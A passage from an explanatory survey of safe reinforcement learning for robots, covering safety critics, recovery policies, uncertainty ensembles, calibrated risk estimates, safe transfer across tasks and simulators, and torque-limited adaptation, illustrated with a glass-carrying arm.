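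This approach needs no label for failure because it treats anything irreversible as unsafe. That is sometimes too strict. A robot that glues two parts together can't undo its work, but it has done nothing dangerous. The approach also treats every manual reset as equally bad, although, as Eysenbach and colleagues point out, breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

Thananjeyan and colleagues developed the idea further in Recovery RL. Their recovery policy only has to reach a nearby state that is safe enough, and it takes over when a safety critic like the one in SQRL predicts failure:

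$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{safe}}(s, a_{\text{task}}) \le \epsilon \\ a_{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The task policy learns only to maximise reward, and the recovery policy learns only to minimise the critic's estimate, so the recovery policy can take actions that the task policy would never propose. If the glass starts to slip, a mask can only choose among the task policy's ways of moving it towards the shelf, but a recovery policy could put it down on the nearest surface.

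Before the agent starts learning the task, the critic and the recovery policy train on recorded examples of violations. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues repeatedly steered the robot into the nearest obstacle. For the manipulation tasks, they guided a gripper towards an object and added random noise once it was close. The recordings do not have to show how to do the task. The critic and the recovery policy continue to learn afterwards.

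The two policies control the same arm, which causes a problem for learning. Suppose the task policy proposes to keep the arm's speed, and the recovery policy slows the arm down instead. If the algorithm stores "slowed down, and the glass steadied", the task policy learns nothing about its own proposal and will probably repeat it. Recovery RL therefore relabels the step and stores "proposed to keep speed, and the arm slowed down", so the task policy learns what its proposals lead to. The critic still learns from the action the robot took. Without relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

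The relabelled data contain no penalty for a rescue beyond the lost progress, so the task policy may learn to rely on being rescued. The results are for the two policies working together, so they do not show that the task policy would be safe alone.

### Recovery RL in simulation and on a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks. Three involve steering a point past obstacles or through a maze, and a fourth is a maze in which the agent sees only camera images. In the other two, a gripper has to pull a block out from among others without toppling any, in one case while another arm moves through the workspace. They scored each method by

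$$\frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{violations} + 1}$$

and report that Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. The score is very sensitive when violations are rare. An agent with 100 successes and no violations scores 101, and a single violation halves that.

SQRL and the other four constrained or penalised methods in the comparison tended to complete the task about as often as Recovery RL, but with many more violations. The comparison favours Recovery RL in one respect, because Thananjeyan and colleagues chose the critic's discount and threshold to suit their own method and then used the same values for SQRL. The discounts were between 0.5 and 0.85, so the critic gave little warning of distant failures, and a method with a good rescue can probably cope better with a late warning.

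In the block tasks, a recovery policy that learned directly from the critic did much worse than one that planned 15 steps ahead with a learned dynamics model. Thananjeyan and colleagues think planning compensates for errors in the critic. On the simpler block task, training without the recorded violations greatly reduced performance, but 1,000 recorded steps worked about as well as 20,000.

They also ran Recovery RL on the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, expensive arms that are somewhat imprecise because cables drive them. The robot had to bring its instrument tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. The policy's only input was a 48-by-64-pixel overhead image, and a separate neural network detected collisions from the robot's motor currents and joint positions. Over three runs per method, Recovery RL scored about three times higher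 than the next best method. In a second task, with a forbidden zone instead of physical obstacles, it again had more successes and fewer violations.

The reported robot experiment compares Recovery RL with unconstrained learning and with a policy penalised according to the critic's estimate. It doesn't include SQRL, so the evidence that SQRL performs worse than Recovery RL comes only from simulation. Three runs of one short task are also a small sample. Even so, the experiment showed that a critic and a recovery policy can work from camera images on a real robot.

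### Missed dangers and failed rescues

Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded whether the recovery policy was in control when each violation happened. If it was not, the critic had failed to detect the danger; otherwise, the critic had detected it but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. The table gives the share of violations in each category for a recovery policy that learned directly from the critic and for one that planned ahead. It omits two of the point-navigation tasks, where violations were extremely rare.

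| Task | Recorded steps before training | Violations among them | Later violations during a rescue: direct | Later violations during a rescue: planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72% | 58% |
| Extracting a block | 20,000 | 363 | 95% | 98% |
| Extracting a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% | not tested |

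When the gripper extracted a block from a static scene, nearly all violations happened while the recovery policy was in control. The critic may still have caused some of these, because a violation counts as a failed recovery even when the critic flagged the danger too late. On the surgical robot, every violation happened while the critic rated the action as acceptable. A better recovery policy would not have prevented any of them, but a more accurate or more pessimistic critic might have.

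The distinction also shows where a person could help. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the critic could call a human supervisor when a good recovery policy is hard to learn. That would work for the static block task, where the critic nearly always raised an alarm, but not for the surgical robot, where it would never have called the supervisor.

### Counting uncertainty as danger

A critic that misses dangers would be less of a problem if we could detect when its predictions were unreliable. A common method is to train an ensemble of networks with different random starting values and check whether they disagree, which they tend to do where they lack data. Eysenbach and colleagues used 20 networks to decide when to abort. With a single network, the agent failed to learn the puck task and still needed many manual resets.

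They also compared three rules for when to abort: if any network predicts trouble, if the average prediction indicates trouble, or only if all the networks predict it. In the grid world with a high threshold, only agents using the third rule explored efficiently. On the simulated robots the choice of rule made little difference, which suggests that the ensemble helped mainly because its estimates were less biased in unfamiliar states.

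Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, build uncertainty into the definition of failure. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, learns a model of the dynamics from an initial set of recorded data. The model is an ensemble, and a state and action count as certain only if its predictions agree closely enough. A safety filter then trains entirely on simulated runs inside the model. It earns 1 point for each step that is both safe and certain, and a simulated run ends with a large penalty if it reaches a failure or leaves the certain region:

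$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the state is safe and the prediction is certain} \\ -\dfrac{1}{1-\gamma} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the arm has only ever carried glasses slowly, the model's predictions for fast carrying will disagree with one another, and the filter learns to avoid fast carrying as if the arm would drop the glass. The filter's value also indicates how long the arm is expected to stay inside the safe and certain region. At a discount of 0.99, a value of 50 means at least 138 steps on average.

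At each step, the filter sets a boundary in the action space. If the policy proposes an action on the forbidden side, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted one. A small penalty discourages unnecessary restrictions. The policy then gathers real data with the filter on. These data improve the model and expand the region where it is certain, so the next filter permits more actions. SQRL, by contrast, keeps its critic fixed during fine-tuning.

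Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole while moving to a goal at the edge of what is physically possible, and on a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables. They averaged each result over ten runs. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than any of the three other methods, and on the cart it failed at most once per run. Among the methods with a safety mechanism, it earned the highest return on the cart and about the same as the best on the walker. A model-based method without any safety mechanism earned more on both.

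The experiments compared Dyna-SAuR with three other methods, but not with CSC, Recovery RL or SQRL. The failure counts exclude failures during the initial data collection. On the walker, the certain region grew less than on the cart, and the return stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues describe this as a limitation in high-dimensional systems.

They also note that safety in the model carries over to the real system only if the model is accurate throughout the region the method treats as certain. The method doesn't rule out that networks trained on the same data agree but are wrong, for instance about a wet patch that appears in none of the recordings.

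The receding-horizon method of October 2026 also uses an ensemble, but it corrects an unsafe action less when its critics' estimates differ more. When the uncertainty term in its formula equals the squared gradient of the safety estimate, the method applies half the full correction. When the term is four times as large as the squared gradient, it applies a fifth. A smaller correction is reasonable if the likely error is a false alarm, but risky if it is a missed danger. The critics also predict over a finite horizon, so the method doesn't have to weigh failures in the far future, but a robot that needs longer than the horizon to stop may get its warning too late.

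### Estimates that match real probabilities

Even a critic trained on plenty of data can mislead if its output does not match the actual probability of failure. If a critic is calibrated, about 5 per cent of the actions it gives a 5 per cent risk lead to failure. Discounting breaks this match, but without a discount, a small risk at every step can make failure look certain from good and bad states alike.

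Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, avoid this by estimating how fast the probability of remaining safe shrinks. For a fixed policy and a large number of steps $t$, that probability is approximately

$$\Pr(\text{no failure by step } t \mid s) \approx c\,\phi(s)\,\lambda^t$$

The number $\lambda$ is the policy's long-run chance of surviving one more step, and it is the same for every starting state. The function $\phi(s)$ describes how safe each state is relative to the others, and $c$ is a constant. $\lambda$ and $\phi$ are the dominant eigenvalue and eigenfunction of the operator that advances the survival probability by one step.

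A small example shows how the two work together. At each step, a steady glass stays steady with probability 0.9 and otherwise tilts. A tilted glass steadies with probability 0.6, stays tilted with probability 0.2 and falls with probability 0.2. The largest eigenvalue of

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.6 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

is about 0.977, so in the long run the arm loses 2.3 per cent of its remaining survival probability with every step. The eigenfunction gives a tilted glass 77 per cent of the value of a steady one. After 100 steps, a glass that started out steady is still intact with a probability of about 10 per cent, and one that started out tilted with a probability of about 8 per cent. An undiscounted critic would give both a risk of 1.

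The same idea applies to actions as well as states, so the estimate can guide a learning policy or screen the actions it proposes. The algorithm learns both quantities from recorded runs and needs no model of the dynamics. Jang and colleagues report that it matched modern methods approximately in reward and safety on standard simulated tasks, so better calibration did not clearly reduce failures. They also used it on a UR3 robot arm in a food preparation task, where it chose sufficiently safe actions from several candidates proposed by an imitation-trained policy.

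The approximation describes the long run, so it can be inaccurate over the first few steps, when a rescue would have to happen. It also assumes that the robot can get from any safe state to any other before it fails, and that the policy stays fixed, but a learning agent keeps changing its policy. Finally, $\lambda$ is hardest to measure when the policy is safest. In 50,000 steps, a robot that fails once in 10,000 steps will fail about five times, and one that fails once in 100,000 will probably not fail at all. The critic therefore needs at least that much experience with one unchanged policy to tell the two apart.

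## When does safety learned in one setting hold in another?

Even an accurate safety critic estimates the probability of failure for only one policy, one environment and one definition of failure. All of these can change when a robot leaves the laboratory. A new task brings a new reward, and therefore a new policy. A different floor or a heavier load changes the dynamics. People may also start to care about a kind of harm that nobody labelled during training.

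### What each change does to a risk estimate

This example uses the arm that carries glasses, with the same probabilities as before but no discounting. A steady glass tilts half the time, and a tilted one falls with probability 0.025 if the arm slows down and 0.2 if it keeps its speed. The arm learned a task without time pressure, so it always slows down. An exact critic therefore estimates a 1.25 per cent risk of a fall when the arm sets off with a steady glass, well below a threshold of 5 per cent. The table shows what happens if the critic stays the same while something else changes.

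| Change in the target setting | Critic's estimate for setting off | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| New reward: speed pays, and the arm no longer slows down | 1.25% | 10% |
| New dynamics: the glasses are wet, and a tilted one falls with probability 0.15 even if the arm slows down | 1.25% | 7.5% |
| New failure: the glasses are full, and a tilted one spills with probability 0.4 | 1.25% | At least 20% |

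After each of these changes, the critic lets the arm start even though the true risk exceeds the threshold. If the glasses are wet, a critic that keeps learning will correct its estimate after some drops. It will never correct its estimate for spills, because the label stays at zero no matter how often the arm spills. A change can also lower the risk, such as when the new glasses have a rubber grip. The critic then blocks actions that have become safe, which reduces reward but doesn't break any glasses.

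The new reward is the least obvious case, because the arm and the glasses behave as before. The critic's estimate of 1.25 per cent assumes that the policy will slow down after a tilt, as the old policy did, but the new policy doesn't. Once the glass tilts, the critic estimates the risk of keeping the speed at 20 per cent. But if every action that the policy proposes keeps the speed, SQRL has no safer action to choose, and its penalty on estimated risk needs many updates to make the policy slow down again.

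### Critics that don't depend on the task

An ordinary critic, like SQRL's, evaluates the next state with the action that the policy would take there. A critic for the safest possible behaviour uses the least risky action instead:

$$Q^{\min}(s,a) = \mathcal{I}(s) + \big(1-\mathcal{I}(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{a'} Q^{\min}(s',a')\big]$$

This equation does not include the reward or the agent's policy, so its solution stays the same when the task changes. Suppose the arm had first learned to hurry and never slow down. An ordinary critic would then put the risk of setting off at 10 per cent and rule it out, even if the new task left plenty of time to slow down. The critic for the safest behaviour puts the risk at 1.25 per cent in both cases.

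That figure is the lowest risk the arm can achieve, and a policy that favours speed won't achieve it on its own. Whenever the policy proposes an action whose risk exceeds the threshold, a safety filter has to carry out the safest action instead. After a tilt, keeping the same speed carries a 20 per cent risk of a drop, so the filter slows the arm down, which reduces the risk to 2.5 per cent. The arm then drops 1.25 per cent of all its glasses, whatever its reward. The filter is less reliable with a learned critic, because choosing the action with the lowest estimated risk favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates.

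A simpler solution, used in SAILR, is to fix one cautious policy and estimate the risk of taking a single action and then following that policy. In *Protective Policy Transfer*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2020) explain why the estimate should include the single action. They train a task policy for a legged robot and a protective policy that keeps it from falling. The protective policy's own value function overrates safety, because the next action may come from the task policy and leave the robot in a state where the protective policy can't save it. They therefore train an estimator of how safe the robot is if it takes one step with the task policy and then switches to the protective policy.

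In new simulated environments, a one-legged hopper scored 1,700.5 on average with this estimator and 1,081.4 with the value function. A two-legged walker also did better with the estimator, while a half-cheetah and a four-legged robot did about equally well with either. Yu and colleagues suggest that more stable robots need the protective policy less, so its value function is accurate enough for them. The estimator takes only the robot's sensor readings as input, so it fits one task policy, whereas a critic that also takes the proposed action can serve any task policy.

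### A guide trained without a task

When the target setting differs from the source only in its reward, an agent can learn to behave safely before anyone knows the task. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train a policy called the safe guide in a source setting that has costs for unsafe events but no task reward. Without a task, the guide might hardly move, so they reward it for the distance it covers at each step and for varying its actions, while keeping its expected cost within a limit. A second policy, the student, later learns the real task in the target setting. The same guide can be reused for many students, as CISR's tuned curricula could.

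In each episode, the student acts first. After the first step that has a cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends, much as the teacher in SRATRL does. The algorithm draws a quarter of its training data from the guide's steps and three quarters from the student's, and gives less weight to actions that the student would be unlikely to take. The student also earns a bonus for acting like the guide:

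$$r' = r + \beta \log \pi_{\text{guide}}(a \mid s)$$

The weight $\beta$ rises while the student's estimated cost exceeds the budget and falls when it doesn't. Suppose a guide for the glass-carrying arm would slow down with probability 0.9 and keep its speed with probability 0.1. With $\beta = 2$, keeping the speed scores the student 4.4 points lower than slowing down. As $\beta$ shrinks, the student can depart further from the guide's behavior to do the task.

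Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in the source setting is also safe in the target setting if both settings have the same actions, the target's cost budget is at least as large, and the information the guide ignores, such as the goal's position, doesn't affect expected cost. As written, the last condition applies to every policy in the target setting. That is too strict, because a policy that heads for the goal will meet more hazards if the goal lies behind them. But the guide ignores the goal, so its safety should still transfer if the goal's position affects neither the dynamics nor the costs. The theorem doesn't cover the student, or mixed episodes in which the guide takes over from wherever the student has left the robot.

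The experiments used three simulated navigation tasks with between one and eight hazardous areas. Each unsafe step counted as 1 point, and the limits were 5, 8 and 25 points for episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Across ten random seeds, only the guide with the handover described above and Expert Guided Policy Optimization behaved safely throughout training. Expert Guided Policy Optimization relied on an expert that already knew the target task, and its student was unsafe once it acted alone. Only Yang and colleagues' student ended up with a safe and successful policy in all three tasks.

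They also tried simply training an agent on the guide's movement reward and then switching it to the real task. With two standard constrained algorithms, this pretraining did not make training in the target setting safe, and it sometimes made learning worse. This supports the point of the glass example, that a policy can become unsafe when it starts to pursue a new reward. The results also depended on whether the guide or the student collected the data. A student that collected all the data itself broke the constraint early in training. When the guide collected all the data, training was safe, but the student did not learn a safe and optimal policy. A fixed schedule that gradually replaced the guide with the student failed to keep training safe in the two harder tasks.

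The main weakness is that the guide takes over only after something has gone wrong. This is acceptable if a robot is allowed to brush against a hazard a few times per episode, but it doesn't help if the first failure breaks a glass. The comparison also leaves out unsafe steps during the guide's own training, as with SQRL's pre-training.

### Cautious first trials under new dynamics

SQRL was tested under only mild changes in dynamics, and its theorem assumes that the source data cover everything the robot will later meet. Yu and colleagues tried larger changes in the same year. They moved three simulated robots from one physics simulator to another and added control delays of 8 to 50 milliseconds. A fourth robot, a simulated Unitree A1 quadruped, trained on flat ground and then had to climb steps 3 centimetres high with limited motor power.

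In the new environment, the protective policy starts in full control. After each safe trial, the algorithm lowers by one step the safety level at which the task policy must hand over control, until the robot falls. It then raises that threshold by one step and starts lowering a second one, the safety level at which the task policy may take control again, until the robot falls once more. The search then ends, so the robot falls at most twice. Using two thresholds stops the robot from switching rapidly between the policies.

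This works only if the protective policy handles new dynamics better than the task policy does. In tests on three of the robots, the protective policy stayed safe for an average of 75 to 100 per cent of the maximum trial length, compared with 15 to 30 per cent for the task policy. This is probably because standing upright depends less on the exact physics than running does.

| Simulated robot | Score with two-threshold search | Score with randomised training only | Score with Bayesian search | Falls during Bayesian search |
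|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,700.5 | 402.0 | 2,092.8 | 7 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,402.2 | 290.2 | 1,536.9 | 9.2 |
| Walker | 1,656.4 | 1,000.4 | 1,947 | 9.3 |
| A1 quadruped | 1,281.6 | 475.2 | 1,615.8 | 10.3 |

Bayesian optimisation of the same thresholds found better settings, but with several more falls. The limit of two falls applies only to the search, and one trial per setting is weak evidence of how safe that setting will be afterwards. If the robot falls one time in five with a given setting, that setting still has an 80 per cent chance of passing its trial. Yu and colleagues did not test the method on a physical robot.

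### Practising with disturbed actions

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keep the guide and the handover of Yang and colleagues, but allow the dynamics to change as well. While the guide trains, they mix a disturbance into each of its actions:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{guide}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{disturbance}}$$

The disturbance is either random noise or chosen by an adversary that learns to make the guide's costs as high as possible. A third variant has no disturbance and instead rewards the guide for more varied actions. The reasoning behind the disturbances is that a change in friction or mass affects a robot in much the same way as an unexpected push. That is plausible for an arm that is heavier than expected, but less so for a wet glass that slips through the gripper, because no disturbance of the arm's torques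 has quite that effect.

Their theorem covers a set of dynamics that the target setting might have. Let $\delta$ be the largest distance between the source dynamics and any member of this set, when both describe only the information that matters for safety. If the guide is safe in the source setting under all dynamics within distance $\delta$ of the source dynamics, it is safe under every member of the set. The theorem also requires conditions on actions, budgets and ignored information like those of Yang and colleagues.

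The result follows almost directly from the definition of $\delta$. It is hard to use because engineers don't know the target dynamics and so can't calculate $\delta$. There is also no general formula for the amount of disturbance $\alpha$ that protects against a given $\delta$, so Zubia and colleagues compare values of $\alpha$ by experiment.

Training a guide with more disturbance is not always better. A guide that does nothing is safe under almost any dynamics, but the student learns nothing from it. A bolder guide can lead to lower total costs because the student learns from it sooner. Zubia and colleagues report that guides trained with disturbances tended to have lower costs in the worst environments without performing worse overall. In challenging environments, some of these guides made the transfer completely safe, but guides trained without disturbances did not.

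### Treating disagreement between simulators as a cost

The standard way to prepare a robot for unknown dynamics is domain randomisation, in which the policy trains in many copies of a simulator that differ in properties such as friction and mass. In a constrained problem, the usual version keeps the average cost over these copies within the budget. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows with a small example that this can fail however close the simulators are to reality. Suppose that the more rewarding of two actions leads to a costly state with probability 0.51 in every simulator and 0.52 in reality, and that the budget allows exactly 0.51. The policy takes that action because its reward is higher. This uses the whole budget in simulation, so the slightly higher probability in reality puts the policy over budget.

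How much margin it needs depends on the gap between the simulated and real dynamics:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}\big[C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(s,a)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, averaged over the states the policy visits and the actions it takes in simulation. $L_C$ is how fast the expected future cost can change as the state changes. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L_C = 1$, a $D$ of 0.001 can add almost 0.1 to the real cost.

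Nobody can measure $D$ without running the real robot, so SPiDR replaces it with something that engineers can calculate in advance. At every step of training, several simulators predict the next state from the same state and action, and the variance $v$ of their predictions, summed over all state variables, raises the cost:

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\,v(s,a)$$

Suppose three simulators predict tilts of 4, 5 and 6 degrees after a slow movement, and 4, 10 and 16 degrees after a fast one. The variances are 1 and 36. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the slow movement adds 0.001 to the cost and the fast one adds 0.036. The arm can still move fast, but fast movements use up its budget sooner. The rest of the training works as in ordinary domain randomisation.

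As and colleagues prove that the resulting policy meets the constraint in the real environment if the penalty is at least as large as the term for the real gap. The variance ensures this only if the real dynamics are close to the average of the simulated ones, the state stays within bounds, and the simulators' predictions are never identical. The first requirement is the most doubtful. If every simulator leaves out the same effect, such as water on the glass, their predictions agree and the penalty is small where it should be large. One encouraging result comes from a simulated racing task in which the training simulator lacked some effects present in the test simulator. SPiDR was the only one of four methods that met the constraint.

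It also met the constraint in all the other simulated tasks, where ordinary domain randomisation did not. In three of these tasks, eight simulators per prediction were enough to meet the constraint, and training took only slightly longer than without the penalty.

As and colleagues then ran the policies on two physical robots without further training. They had trained each method with five random seeds, and they tested each policy in five trials on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a Unitree Go1 quadruped. SPiDR stayed within the cost limit on both robots, while domain randomisation far exceeded it on both despite having met it in simulation. On the quadruped, SPiDR completed every trial without falling. RAMU, an earlier robust method, followed the commands in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, although it ran with default settings and might have done better with tuning.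 On the race car, SPiDR's cautious policy also earned more reward, because the faster policy often overshot its target.

The samples are small and the constraint limits average cost, so these results don't establish a low rate of rare accidents. But they are strong evidence that a policy can meet its constraint in simulation and violate it on a real robot. The penalty can also keep a robot away from places that are safe but hard to simulate.

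### When the simulator leaves out part of the robot

Engineers sometimes simplify a simulator to make learning faster. A quadrotor has to tilt to fly sideways, and tilting takes a moment. A simpler model treats the craft as reaching whatever tilt the policy chooses at once, but the real craft lags behind the command. Engineers call this kind of machine a cascade system because its tilt affects its position but not the reverse.

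Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, calculate how much safety this simplification can cost. A policy trained on the simple model, with a permitted failure probability of $\delta$, sends its tilt commands to an ordinary low-level controller on the full system. The probability of staying safe for the whole episode is then at least

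$$1 - \delta - \frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0 + \beta D)$$

$e_0$ is the initial difference between the commanded and actual tilt, and $D$ is the total amount by which the command changes during the episode. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the controller. A fraction $\alpha$ of the error remains after each step, and each change in the command adds $\beta$ times its size to the error. $L$ measures how strongly an error in tilt changes the probabilities of the next position and speed. The result requires the simple model and the full system to move identically at the same tilt, so it covers a lagging controller but not a gust of wind that the simple model lacks.

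The bound is useful only for short or smooth flights. Suppose $L$ is 0.1, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.8, and the initial error is zero. If the command changes by a total of $D = 0.1$ radians, the bound falls by 4 percentage points. If the command changes by 0.02 radians at each of 200 steps, $D$ is 4 and the bound falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

Rabiei and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and had to reach a target at the edge of the permitted area. They tried controllers of different speed and damping, with 100 starting positions for each. The quadrotor left the permitted area only with slow, weakly damped controllers, which also had the largest tracking errors. Each of the other controllers had no failures in 100 flights, so its true failure rate is probably under 3 per cent, a limit close to the 2.5 per cent that the policy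 was allowed in training. Rabiei and colleagues did not calculate the bound for this quadrotor, so the test supports the predicted trend but not the bound's numerical value.

### Learning that continues after transfer

SPiDR and the cascade method deploy a finished policy. A robot that keeps learning after transfer needs a check on every new policy it tries. SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, uses the cautious policy it starts with, called the prior policy, for this purpose. At step $t$, the learner may take its proposed action $a_t$ only if

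$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t,a_t) < d$$

and otherwise the prior policy acts. Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost that the robot has incurred so far in the episode, $Q$ is a deliberately high estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the prior policy, and $d$ is the budget. Suppose the budget is 5 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 3.2. An action whose discounted estimate is 1.5 is allowed, while one with an estimate of 2.1 is not. Because the critic assesses the prior policy and not the learner, its estimates don't become outdated each time the learner changes.

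The cost estimate comes from an ensemble of learned models of the dynamics, and it is higher where the models disagree. The learner trains inside the average model. A simulated run ends as soon as the rule would hand control to the prior policy, and the learner then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would still earn. It therefore learns to avoid handovers only when it can do better by itself. It also earns a bonus for visiting states where the models disagree. Data from those states improve the models and lower the cost estimates, so the rule later permits more actions.

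Wendl and colleagues guarantee that, with high probability, every training episode stays within the budget. The guarantee requires a prior policy that meets the constraint under every model considered plausible at the start. It also assumes Gaussian noise, known limits on how sharply the dynamics, reward and cost can change, dynamics of limited complexity, and a model whose uncertainty bounds always contain the truth. Under the same assumptions, they bound how much less reward the agent collects during learning than the best safe policy would. The average shortfall per episode tends to zero if the remaining uncertainty shrinks quickly enough.

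The proof also requires a very large allowance for uncertainty. With $\gamma = 0.99$, four state variables, a noise level of 0.1 and the remaining constants set to 1, the theorem multiplies the model's uncertainty by 2,970. An uncertainty of 0.001 then adds about 3 to the estimated cost of each step. A robot with a budget of 5 would therefore switch to the prior policy almost at once.

The rule also appears to allow too much risk when failure is a matter of chance. Suppose that each fast step of the glass-carrying arm drops the glass with probability 0.04, that the prior policy never drops it, and that the budget is 0.05. Until the glass falls, the arm has incurred no cost, so every fast step passes the check. The probability that the arm drops the glass within 20 such steps is about 56 per cent. A rule that added up the risks already taken, instead of the costs already incurred, would stop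 the arm after its first fast step. SOOPER's rule is better suited to costs that build up gradually, such as time spent too close to an obstacle.

In simulation, Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies under altered dynamics on five tasks, then continued learning under the true dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five. On each task, its final return matched or beat that of every other method that stayed within the limit. It also remained safe when the prior policy was learned from 2 million recorded steps, and when the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart using only small greyscale images.

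Their hardware test used a remote-controlled race car driving around three tyres to a goal, with 60 control decisions per second. The prior policy came from a simulator, and learning continued on the real car. Over five repetitions, the car's reward roughly doubled. Its cost, averaged over the repetitions, stayed within the limit throughout, though a single run may have exceeded it. Even so, this is stronger evidence for safe exploration than a test of a finished policy, because the car was learning as it drove.

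### What may change and what must stay the same

SPiDR and SOOPER complement each other, because a policy trained with SPiDR could serve as SOOPER's prior policy. Both still need the source and target settings to have something in common.

| Method | What may change | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Safe guide of Yang and colleagues | The reward and the position of the goal | The actions, the costs and the dynamics that affect them; a budget at least as large |
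| Protective policy of Yu and colleagues | The dynamics and the terrain | The task and the definition of a fall; a protective policy that still works |
| Disturbed guide of Zubia and colleagues | The reward, and the dynamics within a limited distance | The actions and the costs; a budget at least as large |
| SPiDR | The dynamics, if they stay close to the simulated ones | The reward, the costs and the budget |
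| Cascade method of Rabiei and colleagues | The delay between a command and its effect | All other dynamics, and the safe area |
| SOOPER | The dynamics, within the initial uncertainty | The costs and the budget; a prior policy that is still safe |

None of these methods covers a kind of failure that nobody has labelled. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the source task may provide no useful safety information if the cost function changes. Robust training doesn't help, because a robot arm that never drops a glass under any friction can still spill what's in it. Held and colleagues' force limit may happen to reduce such harm, but it too relies on a safety constraint that people wrote beforehand.

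Once somebody notices the new failure, engineers can add it to the label. If the sensors captured the spills, the engineers can relabel the old recordings and retrain the critic without causing more spills. If the sensors recorded only joint angles and the position of the glass, the robot has to collect new examples, preferably where spills do no harm.

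## How can a robot limit the damage it does while it adapts?

SPiDR and SOOPER are designed to keep failures rare when a robot moves to a new setting. Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer (Held et al.) instead allows for the mistakes a policy trained in simulation will make on a real robot, and keeps the robot's force low until they are rare. It puts the same cap on the torque of every joint and lowers the cap again if the robot becomes less safe.

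This resembles the graduated freedom that a teacher gives a student in CISR, where good results also loosen the safeguard, but here nothing rescues the robot from a dangerous state. A safety critic might allow a fast movement over an empty table and refuse the same movement beside a shelf of glasses, whereas the cap is the same in both places because it depends on the robot's recent behaviour as a whole. The cap therefore needs no risk estimate for each action, but it slows the robot even where speed would be harmless.

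### From a damage budget to a torque limit

The method needs a safety constraint on states, such as a maximum tilt for a cup. The unsafe rate, $p_u$, is the share of time steps on which the robot breaks this constraint. Held and colleagues assume that only those steps can cause damage, and that none causes more than some maximum, $d_{\max}$. The average damage per step is then at most

$$\mathbb{E}[d] \le p_u\, d_{\max}$$

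If a robot tilts its cup too far on 10 per cent of steps and can spill at most two almonds each time, it spills at most 0.2 almonds per step on average.

The next assumption is that the maximum damage is proportional to the torque limit, $d_{\max} = \alpha\, T_{\lim}$. Dividing the permitted damage by the constant $\alpha$ gives a budget $D_{\text{safe}}$ in newton-metres (N·m), the unit of torque, and the requirement becomes

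$$p_u\, T_{\lim} \le D_{\text{safe}}$$

The more often a robot is unsafe, the less torque it may use. Engineers can't convert a budget of 0.5 N·m into spilled almonds or broken glasses until they measure $\alpha$, which Held and colleagues did not do.

The starting limit has to be below the budget. Since $p_u$ cannot exceed 1, the first batch of episodes then stays within the budget even if every step is unsafe. After each batch, the algorithm updates the policy, measures the unsafe rate, predicts the rate for the next batch, $p'_u$, and sets

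$$T_{\lim} = \frac{D_{\text{safe}}}{p'_u}, \qquad p'_u = p_u + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$$

The algorithm has to predict the next batch's rate because that batch will use a new policy and a new limit, while the measured rate comes from the old ones. $\Delta_1$ accounts for the change in limit and $\Delta_2$ for the change in policy.

### Predicting how much worse the robot might get

For each joint, the policy draws a torque at random from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and the robot cuts anything beyond the limit down to the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 N·m and the policy proposes 1.4. The joint applies 1, but if the limit rises to 1.2, it will apply 1.2. A proposal of 0.7 has the same effect under both limits. Raising the limit therefore changes only the proposals beyond the old limit, and Held and colleagues assume that all of these lead to unsafe states:

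$$\Delta_1 = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\Pr(|T| \ge T_{\lim} \mid s)\big]$$

If the proposals for a joint centre on zero with a standard deviation of half the limit, $\Delta_1$ is about 0.046. This value is the same however small the increase in the limit. The derivation covers a single torque, but the robot's arm has seven joints. If each independently exceeded its limit on 4.6 per cent of steps, at least one would do so on about 28 per cent of steps.

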